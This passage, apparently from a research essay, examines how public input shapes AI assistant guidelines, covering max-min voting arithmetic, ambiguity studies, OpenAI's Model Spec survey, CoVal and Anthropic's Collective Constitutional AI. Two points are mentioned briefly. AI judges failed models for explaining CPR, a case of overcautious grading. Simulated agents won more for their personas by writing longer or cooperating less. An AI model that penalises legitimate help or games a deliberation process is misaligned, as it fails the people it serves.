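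The other rule told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, admit its lack of expertise, and give only generic advice. In one test case, the judges failed every model shown because the models explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the judges for following the rule's narrow wording over its purpose, and the rule for being imprecise.

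The Collective Dialogues medical policy handles this case better. Under a clause that specifically mentions CPR, the assistant should first direct the user to emergency services, then give instructions approved by public health authorities if the user can carry them out safely. This clause was one of the least popular in the medical policy, with 65% support.

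## Why agreement and detail pull apart

The Collective Dialogues clauses show no clear link between detail and support. Still, there is reason to expect detail to reduce support, because a detailed clause makes several commitments and each one gives someone a reason to reject it.

### Counting commitments

Imagine a first-aid clause with five parts. The assistant should advise on minor injuries, ask first whether it's an emergency, rely only on public health authorities, link to its source, and never name a medicine. Suppose that a share p of people accept each part, that people approve the clause only if they accept every part, and that accepting one part makes a person no more likely to accept another. With k parts, the share who approve the clause is

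p^k

If 90% of the public accept each of the clause's five parts, 59% (0.9^5) approve the clause. If only 80% of the most reluctant group accept each part, 33% (0.8^5) of that group approve it.

| Parts in the clause | Approval if 90% accept each part | Approval if 80% accept each part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% |

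When the clause grows from one part to five, it loses about a third of its total support but more than half of its support in the reluctant group. Max-min scores a text only by its support in that group, so it penalizes detail more than a total vote does.

The penalty also depends on who objects to what. Suppose two parties are the same size, and each of a clause's five parts puts off 20% of one party and nobody in the other. If the same party dislikes all five parts, its approval is 33%, the other party's is 100%, and the total is 66%. If one party dislikes three parts and the other dislikes two, their approval is 51% and 64%, and the total is 58%. The one-sided clause therefore beats the balanced one in a total vote but loses to it under max-min.

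### When objections overlap

In practice, the same people often object to several parts. If the same 10% of the public reject all five parts, 90% still approve of the clause. If nobody objects to more than one part, approval falls to 50%. More realistically, suppose 5% of people reject any restriction on AI assistants and account for half of the objections to each part. Approval of the five-part clause is then 72%. If 10% of the reluctant group reject any restriction, that group's approval is 50% instead of 33%.

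People also accept policies containing clauses they dislike. More people approved the medical policy than approved its least popular clause, which couldn't happen if one disliked clause always made people reject the whole policy.

Some details have hardly any opponents, and the instruction to always suggest a medical professional seems to be one of them. If 99% of people accept each of five such details, at least 95% accept all five.

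### Vagueness doesn't reliably win votes

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected ambiguous statements to get broader support, because they postpone disagreement until someone applies them, but did not find that they did. Konya, who led the Collective Dialogues paper, also co-wrote this one.

They measured a text's ambiguity by how much readers disagree when they apply it to cases. If a share x of the readers' verdicts are that the text permits a case, the case scores

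4x(1 − x)

A case's score is 0 when all readers agree on the verdict and 1 when their verdicts split evenly. A text's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases. To cover hundreds of statements, the researchers used an AI model to simulate the readers' verdicts. On 20 university speech policies that people also judged, the AI's ranking and the human ranking had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

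The researchers then scored statements from four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous statements did not reliably get more agreement from the less favorable of the two opinion groups in any of the four conversations. They got slightly less in the conversation about energy.

Dong and colleagues also studied the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for small groups to agree on. In groups that started out divided, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while disagreement hardly changed. They suggest that an ambiguous statement may not reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

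These results count against the idea that a drafter can win over opponents just by being vague. They are a weaker test of the arithmetic, because Polis statements are short and have little room for many commitments. The statements also differ in content, so an ambiguous one may be unpopular for unrelated reasons. Nobody checked the AI readers' judgments against people's in the Polis or Habermas Machine data.

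Drafters may still write vaguely if they think it wins support. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for those whose policies got the most support. An AI model predicted that support from interviews with 90 people. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only how support was distributed. One student who saw only the distribution described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another, who could hear the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

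Both sets of students ended with predicted support of about 70% to 75%, and their policies were about equally specific, at 1.68 and 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 3. The subject affected specificity much more, with students writing more specific policies on the minimum wage, where it is hard to propose anything without giving a number, than on hiring. A team may therefore get more detail by changing the question it asks.

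### Ten ways to write one statement

Low and colleagues compared agreement and detail more directly in May 2026. On the deliberation site Habermolt, each user's AI agent writes an opinion for the user, can propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposals. The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares the proposals in pairs. For each of ten deliberations from the site, the researchers obtained consensus statements using ten methods, including Habermolt's own.

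Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the statements. To measure representativeness, a judge read each user's profile and opinion and chose whether a statement from the method under test or one from a baseline represented that user better. The baseline statement came from a single AI call that read all the opinions and wrote down the majority's position. The win rate is the share of users for whom the method's statement won, excluding users for whom the judge's choice changed with the order of the statements. The baseline's win rate is 0.50 by definition. The judges also rated each statement on the five-level actionability scale.

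| Method | Win rate (GPT judge) | Win rate (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single AI call, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single AI call, told to find the strongest position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's deployed method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different tally | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
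| AI-written proposals, ranked by agents | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Four other methods | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.42 | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

Both judges rated the deployed method the most representative, and the prompt to be specific was the most actionable. Low and colleagues explain that a statement close to everyone's views has to stay near what people already agree on, while one that names an actor or a deadline takes a position that some will reject.

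The GPT and Claude judges differ sharply on how much the detail reduces representativeness. The specific statements lost to the baseline about three times out of four with the GPT judge, but with the Claude judge they beat it 87% of the time and came within six points of the deployed method. No humans rated the statements, so nobody knows which judge is closer to what the users would have thought. Win rates also measure preference rather than approval, so users who preferred the baseline might still have accepted the specific statement.

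The evidence for a tradeoff between representativeness and actionability comes from only one of the ten methods. Among the other nine, the more representative methods were not less actionable, and the deployed method did fairly well on both measures. Four methods did badly on both, so less representative statements are not always more actionable.

The top actionability scores are also partly a result of the test's design. The prompt included instructions to name institutions and say who does what by when, and the rating scale gives higher scores for the same features. Dong and colleagues found that when AI models rate a text's ambiguity directly, their ratings only weakly match how much people disagree about applying it, so the specific statements may sound more usable than they are.

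The baseline prompt also asked for a specific statement, and Habermolt's agents had instructions to rank vague statements low, but neither method averaged above 2.2. The prompt that worked listed the details to include. For a behavior guideline, drafters could ask for the situation, the required action and the exceptions.

### A thousand early agreements

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) also encountered easy agreement, on a larger scale, in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In this Google DeepMind study from November 2026, a language model wrote 368 personas based on the makeup of the US population. In each deliberation, AI agents interviewed five personas and argued on their behalf, while another agent drafted a policy of three to ten short rules for AI swarms, large groups of AI agents working together.

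The researchers ran 1,000 of these deliberations, and every one stopped at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. On average, the personas rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and another group's policy 3.97. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in the other group's 69% of the time.

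The format probably made agreement easy, because a group could add one persona's favorite rule without dropping anyone else's. Some rules were also nearly universal. For example, 916 of the 1,000 policies required humans to approve some kinds of action before the swarm took them. The real disagreement may be about which actions need approval, which that principle leaves open.

To bring out disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the agents had to choose between consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. More money for one priority now meant less for another. The researchers compared each persona's preferred budget with the group's final one:

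similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a persona wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, 20% of the money goes to different priorities than the persona wanted, and the similarity is 80. In a run where all the agents used Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75, so about a quarter of the money went to different priorities. The same 368 personas who had readily agreed on rules did have conflicting preferences, although the topics had changed as well as the format.

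Simulated personas are useful for this kind of test because a team can run a procedure a thousand times, notice that it never brings out a conflict, and fix it before recruiting anyone. But personas can't show how many real people would accept a policy. Anthis and colleagues write that they don't intend their simulations as accurate forecasts of human behavior. Language models may also agree with each other more than people do. Low and colleagues found that agents on Habermolt wrote more similar opinions from memory than after interviewing their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words.

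The researchers later tested the process with 746 people, but only with budgets, so it is unknown whether real participants would also have been satisfied so quickly by a list of rules.

### Agreeing on the case

More detail can also make agreement easier, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Judges who disagree about the nature of liberty or equality can often agree on who should win a case and on a narrow reason for it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Similarly, people can support the same law to protect endangered species without settling whether the right reason is an obligation to nature, the stability of ecosystems, or the chance that an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

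According to Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people in legal disputes who disagree on an abstraction "move to a level of greater particularity". *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies the idea to AI alignment and repeats his warning that announcing general principles can stamp out differing views. In the case of the child's burned hand, one voter may care about the parent's right to information and another about keeping minor injuries out of hospitals, but both can agree that the assistant should tell the parent to cool the burn.

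This is compatible with the arithmetic because added detail can make a clause either harder or easier to accept. Most clauses have the form "in this situation, do this". Requiring more of the assistant gives people more to commit to and more reasons to object, while adding conditions to the situation makes the clause apply to fewer cases, so people commit to less. GPT-4 dropped such a condition when it drafted the vaccine clause on sources. Anyone who accepts GPT-4's broader clause should also accept it with the condition restored, and so might some people who objected to the broader one. But narrow clauses leave more cases undecided, so a developer needs more of them.

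Moving to particulars doesn't always help. Sunstein's own examples include people who agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Unlike survey participants, judges also have to reach a decision, and they share legal training and a body of earlier rulings. Participants would probably agree about the burn and disagree about the dose of painkiller, so teams that draft from concrete cases have to find out which cases people agree on.

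### General clauses as a frame

General clauses are also useful. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) describes agreement on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech as crucial to making constitutions. In the earlier lectures, Sunstein points out that legislators could often create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", without first settling every detail. Konya and colleagues similarly suggest that the policies from their process can guide people who write more complex ones.

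A general clause can also stay useful longer than a detailed one. Nobody in 2023 could list every medical question an assistant would get in 2026, but a clause about trusted sources can cover a kind of source that didn't exist when people voted.

The weakness of this defense is that, as Sunstein notes, much of the key work of filling in the details then falls to people who never agreed to the principle. In law, judges usually fill in the details in published opinions, and legislators can respond by changing the law. With AI guidelines, a company's staff may do it in private, and if they don't, the model does so one answer at a time.

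Dong and colleagues give the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point. The question's wording left doubt about what a "Yes" would have authorized. Canada later gave its House of Commons the power to judge whether such a question is clear before a province votes on it.

A frame is only useful if it rules out some ways of filling it in. "Trusted sources" allows a ranking with medical societies at the top or the bottom, so it gives whoever writes the ranking almost no direction. The vaccine clause that prefers medical journals to a drug company's information would rule out any ranking that put the company first.

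### Getting the detail back

Low and colleagues suggest having an AI rewrite the statement that ranks highest on agreement to make it more specific, but they didn't test this. The rewrite would add commitments that nobody had accepted, so it would need another vote. Adding one detail at a time and showing each version to a different random part of the sample would help the team see how each detail affects agreement. A sentence saying that first aid doesn't count as treatment advice might not reduce agreement at all, while one that lets the assistant give the dose printed on the package might reduce it by 20 points. The team could keep the first and take the second back to the public as an open question.

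Forced tradeoffs suit questions like the second. Voters could choose between giving the printed dose, refusing, and referring the parent to a pharmacist, with no option as vague as "be careful with medicines". Budget shares wouldn't work here, since a model can't follow an instruction to be 30% in favor of giving the dose. The DeepMind results suggest that people don't mind having to choose. Those who discussed a budget directly with AI agents rated the process 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for those whose agent discussed it for them. In the simulated budget discussions, though, agents got more of what their personas wanted if they wrote longer messages or cooperated less, a problem that a ballot with fixed options avoids.

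Changing the ranking rule helps only if the new rule takes detail into account. In the calculation, the one-part clause beats the five-part clause under both max-min and a total vote. On Habermolt, tallying the same rankings differently barely changed either score, although neither tally was a bridging rule. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used max-min and a model like Aligned's that separates agreement from viewpoint, both of which measure only who agrees.

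*Generative Social Choice* (2023) chooses a slate of statements for different groups instead of a single text. In one test on abortion, the 20 people matched to the pro-life statement were very critical of the three pro-choice ones. A slate can keep each statement specific, but an assistant that has to give one answer still needs a way to choose which statement to follow.

A better rule would require a minimum level of agreement, then choose the most specific draft that meets it. Readers' agreement on test cases could measure specificity. Suppose the minimum is 50% in every group. If objections to each part are independent and 80% of the most reluctant group accept each one, the first-aid clause could keep three of its five parts. If the minimum applied only to the total vote, the clause could keep all five.

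## Drafting from concrete cases

Another way to write guidelines is to show people particular situations, ask how the assistant should respond, and infer rules from their answers. As Sunstein argued about judges, people who disagree about a principle can sometimes agree on a case. They can say which of two answers about a child's burn is better without defining "trusted sources". But someone still has to decide which rule to write down, because different rules can fit the same answers. If most people prefer the answer that tells the parent to cool the burn, they may think that first aid doesn't count as treatment advice, or they may like a short answer for a frightened parent.

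### Two grant projects that began with cases

One of the ten grant teams, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview people about what matters in a specific situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot turned each interview into a "values card", which states what a good answer should do, such as help the person find someone with more life experience to talk to. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which was wiser for that situation. The moral graph records these comparisons, and each link connects two cards in one context. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value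 wasn't judged the wisest. Cards from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought abortion advice, often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand. A card gives a model more specific guidance than a word like "freedom", but it doesn't settle what the model should do when two good aims conflict within one answer.

Case Law for AI Policy, a project by Kevin Feng's team, borrows the courts' method of deciding new disputes by comparing them with earlier ones. Experts judge sets of related cases, and their judgments guide the assistant on similar requests. A set might contain several versions of a tenant's question about an eviction, with the hearing a month away in one and tomorrow in another. If the experts' judgment changes between the two, the drafter has found a boundary that a general clause would probably have missed. Klingefjord and colleagues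 see such case-specific directions as a response to vague constitutions, but they object that the organizers have to decide in advance whose expertise counts. That is a bigger problem for advice about abortion than for advice about eviction, where it is at least reasonable to start with licensed lawyers.

### OpenAI's 2025 survey

In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which about 1,000 people judged answers to prompts where the ideal behavior was open to dispute. The participants came from 19 countries, and about a third of the participants lived in the US. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

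Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated criteria that a good answer might meet. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. The participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers by applying the Spec's text.

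People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the text. So it may have ranked some answers first because people tend to like them rather than because the Spec calls for them. A useful control would have the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the Spec's wording would account for very little of the match.

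### From disagreements to proposed wording

OpenAI focused on the largest gaps. It proposed a clarification when people wanted what the Spec already intended but the wording allowed another interpretation, and a change of principle when people wanted something the Spec didn't support. The team tried two ways of drafting these proposals.

In the automated version, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording, gave the revised Spec to the ranker, and selected the wording that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants' order. One variant looked at large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another at one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. Their proposals largely overlapped.

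This test rewards specificity more than the justification score in Collective Dialogues did, which let GPT-4 leave a detail out of a clause without losing any points. A platitude would probably leave the ranker's order unchanged, so it would have no advantage over the old text. To do better, the new wording has to change the ranker's verdicts on actual cases. Another model might apply the same wording differently, and OpenAI warns that the results can change with the model used. Wording can also fit the surveyed conversations closely and fail on others, so a fair test would need some conversations that the drafting model hadn't seen.

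In the other version, a researcher read the preferences as a whole and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported the intent of each change, contradicted it, or were irrelevant to it. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But a researcher can't read the reasons of a million people, and two researchers might draft different rules after reading the same thousand people's reasons.

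OpenAI admits that deciding whether comments on single conversations support a more general rule "is not an exact science". Its staff then weighed the proposals against planned product changes, safety policy, and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. The more authority a rule had in the Spec, the less likely OpenAI was to change it.

### What changed in the Model Spec

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, reproduces one adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the unique characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", with the same exception, and adds that this applies "regardless of the political topic or the subject of the political content". The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI,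 2025) includes the new wording.

The first two requests below are examples from the Spec, and the third is hypothetical:

| Request | Under the old wording | Under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive speech for Candidate X in an upcoming election | Unclear, since a speech for one candidate may not be "general" | Allowed |
| A letter that uses a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Not allowed | Not allowed |
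| A speech about pension cuts for a retirees' club | Unclear | Still unclear, since retirees are a demographic group but the speech may not exploit anything about them |

The change settles the first case without affecting the second. "General" now refers to the speech's audience rather than its subject, so two readers are much more likely to agree about an ordinary campaign speech. The edit is small, but someone reading only the old sentence could easily have missed the problem.

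According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI didn't adopt the participants' preferences in two other areas. In one, many participants favored more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

An example in the Spec shows why judging single cases can mislead here. A 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not a case built around his own circumstances. OpenAI explains that otherwise people could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. A survey participant who sees only this conversation could reasonably prefer the tailored answer, because the conversation doesn't show what thousands of other users could do with the same permission.

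The second area was erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it and OpenAI already meant to allow it in some form, but the company said it needed more research and product work first. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive announced in October 2025 that the feature would soon reach verified adults. By March 2026 the company was retreating from it after technical problems, including trouble removing references to bestiality and incest, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the restrictions still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

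The survey's total effect on the Spec is hard to measure. In its notes on the September 2025 update, OpenAI credits the process with "several other improvements" but doesn't list them. It doesn't mention public input in its notes on the next three updates, up to August 2026. The October 2025 version also has an example in which the assistant agrees to write a paragraph against conversion therapy, labeled as a critique of a pseudoscientific practice. This example may have come from the third area of disagreement.

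OpenAI did not ask the participants to review its final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes earlier pilots in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules. For the political clause, OpenAI could have shown participants the new sentence with the speech for Candidate X and asked whether this was what they had meant.

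### Criteria instead of verdicts

The same survey also produced a dataset of scoring criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ranking shows which answer people preferred but not why. So after ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six prewritten criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

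These criteria often conflict. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are meant to be compatible, which the researchers chose with the help of language models and human review. For this prompt, the core set calls for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies, and a mention of the effects on gender equality, even though some participants wanted only the economics.

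To score an answer against the full set, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives a little extra weight to criteria with more raters. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 8, and that nobody else got to rate, also contributes 8 × 1 = 8. For the core set, the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

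Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Each person ranked three answers: the original favorite, a rewrite that followed the crowd's criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about 75% of pairs for the full set and 76% for the core set. The combined ranking is easier to predict because averaging cancels out some individual differences.

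The four core criteria predicted people's rankings as well as the full set of about 15. If that holds for guidelines, a drafter could cover most of what people care about in a case with a few well-chosen requirements and avoid the loss of support that comes with each extra detail.

Even a criterion for a single prompt can be vague. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires at least three conversation starters and a short script, which anyone can check. Another requires the assistant to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The chat version of GPT-5 got full marks for this, although its answer left a blank for the family's own belief. A stricter reader would have failed it. The same core set also prohibits the assistant from expressing personal opinions, which is hard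 to reconcile with affirming a moral position.

### Principles from reasons and from general values

Bell and colleagues' Grounded Constitutional AI, also published in 2026, draws on both cases and general statements. Its contextual principles come from a dataset in which people compared two answers to a prompt and wrote their reasons. Its general principles come from a separate survey in which people described what an AI should do regardless of its task.

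Annotators' written reasons help because a choice between two answers can have many explanations. In one prompt, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English, and the other asks what a flurk and a glooben are. The annotator preferred the second and wrote that the first was a little snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, a drafter might conclude that people like longer and more precise answers.

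The method works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement of values as one or more principles.
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. The language model summarizes the most central principles in each group.
4. The researchers score the summaries and take the best five of each type.

For a contextual principle, the score measures how well it predicts people's choices:

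score = correct predictions / (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9)

The 9 added to the denominator prevents a principle from scoring highly after one or two lucky predictions, but it also puts specific principles at a disadvantage. A principle that is relevant to only 8 comparisons and correct in all of them scores 8/17, or 47%, while a broad one that is relevant to 91 and correct in 70 scores 70/100, or 70%. A rule about children's burns would have little chance of scoring highly unless the dataset contained many comparisons about them.

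The rewriting step also loses detail, so starting from a concrete case doesn't guarantee a specific rule. In another example, a user asked for an in-depth explanation of a topic without naming the topic. The annotator preferred the answer that described how the explanation would work, and the language model turned the annotator's reason into "Provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness". This principle leaves out the situation it came from, just as GPT-4 dropped the condition from the vaccine clause. It therefore also applies to people who don't want an outline, such as a parent with a crying child.

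Bell and colleagues also show how much the choice of prompts matters. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the reasons people gave for preferring an answer, but in 11.5% of their general statements. For safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%. Chatbots already avoid most unfair or dangerous answers in everyday conversations, so people comparing answers from those conversations have little reason to mention fairness or safety.

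When participants compared the combined constitution with one from the older method, which used only people's choices between answers, all 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the combined one. The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. By the researchers' own assessment, the model trained on the combined constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other. Since the newer method also used people's written reasons, the general principles may not explain the whole difference.

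The method produced a combined constitution that nobody had voted for. Bell and colleagues call the output a set of candidates and write that developers should check it with the people it affects before using it to train a model.

### What each approach misses

Collective Dialogues and OpenAI's survey were of similar size, so they make a useful comparison:

| | Collective Dialogues | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
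|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Clauses often lack limits and exceptions | Verdicts concern exact answers, but someone has to generalize from them |
| Deliberation | Background reading, arguments and other people's answers | Individual judgments with written reasons |
| Trade-offs | Discussed in general terms before drafting | Visible within one answer, but not between principles or across many conversations |
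| What the organizers choose | The topic, the background material and the questions | The prompts and the four answers |
| Approval of the resulting rule | A public vote on the final text | None |

The last row matters most for any claim that a guideline is what the public wants. People can rank answers sensibly and still reject the guideline that a researcher derives from their rankings. Participants in the moral graph trial judged whether the resulting graph as a whole was fair, but not whether they accepted a particular instruction.

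Rankings also don't show which answers people can accept, and bridging depends on that information. CoVal's ratings provide some of it, but the core set favors criteria with high average ratings, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the set often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A criterion that most people rate very highly can therefore be included even if it offends a minority.

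CoVal also had too few people per prompt to measure whether opposing groups agreed. Each prompt had about 17 participants, so a group that makes up a fifth of the sample would have three or four. The nearly 1,000 prompts do give a drafter a wide view of where problems might lie.

Neither approach is clearly better at handling trade-offs. OpenAI notes that its participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the assistant. Participants in Collective Dialogues discussed trade-offs but didn't have to settle any in the final vote. People judging a case have to choose one answer, but they can learn about its wider consequences in a dialogue.

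### A dialogue for priorities and cases for boundaries

A team could use a dialogue to find out what people care about, then use cases to work out what the limits of each rule should be. For example, people in a dialogue might broadly agree that parents should be able to get practical help at night and that the assistant shouldn't risk a child's health. Those two priorities don't settle whether the assistant should state a dose when a parent asks how much of a children's painkiller to give.

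Participants could then help write the cases. Staff could ask them to "describe a situation where this rule would give the wrong answer", so that the results depend less on the prompts staff happened to think of. The team could also add real user requests and vary one feature at a time. For example, the parent might have the package in hand or have lost it, the child might have already taken a different medicine, or a babysitter might ask instead of a parent.

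A new sample of people would judge which answers are acceptable and which is best. The busiest participants in OpenAI's survey judged 20 cases each. If 1,000 people did the same with a set of 40 cases, each case would get 500 judgments, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. A group that made up a fifth of the sample would have 100 judgments per case and a margin of about ±10 points. The team could then apply max-min to the answers to each case and see where groups really differ.

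If every group accepts giving the printed dose to a parent who has the package, the drafters can add that case to the clause as an exception, with a sample answer beside it. If people disagree about what to do when the parent has lost the package, the drafters could put the competing rules on a ballot, or leave the question to medical experts and say so in the text. In the final vote, people would see the clause together with the cases it decides, so they would know what they were approving. Readers who hadn't helped write the clause could also use those cases as a guide when applying it to new ones.

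Some questions need another round of dialogue after participants have judged the cases. In the example of the father asking about his vote, the organizers could explain how a campaign might pose as thousands of different voters, let participants discuss it, and ask them to judge his request again. If most people still wanted the tailored answer, OpenAI would need to explain a real disagreement with the public. If they changed their minds, OpenAI could justify its rule with a reason the public had considered and accepted.

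## Using public text to train and judge models

Developers can also test public text by training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on a different text. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reported the first results, and a paper of the same name by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave a full account. The team trained two small models that differed only in their written principles, using a list from the public for one and the "Standard" list that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude for the other.

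### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The team recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because in pilots without this filter many submissions were off topic or made no sense. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than the general public.

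Participants used a version of Polis that required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person. Moderators cut the list to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

The researchers then ranked the statements with Polis's measure of agreement across the two opinion groups. The cutoff was a score of 0.723, roughly what a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it. They chose it by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's list and going down the public ranking until they had 95 there too. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

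The final text leaves out some difficult questions. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither won support from both groups, so the text doesn't address the choice. It also has no rule on medical advice, although one of the team's 21 starter statements was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. Anthropic's own list has a medical advice rule, with an exception for general questions about biology and medicine. Hardly any of the 75 public principles have exceptions or conditions on when they apply.

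### Turning rules into comparisons

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two possible answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and the developers use these choices to train the final model. The researchers therefore reworded each public statement to fit the template "Choose the response that...". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

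The reworded principle asks for a comparison between answers and sets no point at which an answer is respectful enough. Even when two answers are both respectful enough for the person who wrote the statement, the grader has to prefer one, and it may well choose the more deferential one.

The template also makes platitudes usable in training. The public list includes instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". These would give a human trainer almost no guidance. The grader picks an answer anyway, so an empty principle produces as much training data as a precise one. Because the wording is so vague, the grader's choice must depend mostly on what it learned earlier.

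Each comparison uses one principle drawn at random, so "least scary" counts as much as "as truthful as possible". The researchers merged duplicate principles to avoid giving some ideas extra weight by accident. Anthropic isn't sure this was right, because keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

### How the two models differed

Huang and colleagues tagged the ideas in both lists by hand and found that roughly 50% overlapped. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's list focused on what to avoid.

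| Measure | Model trained on the public list | Model trained on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Training on the public text caused no measurable loss in the model's knowledge or mathematical ability. Elo scores are calculated from people's choices between two models, and a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

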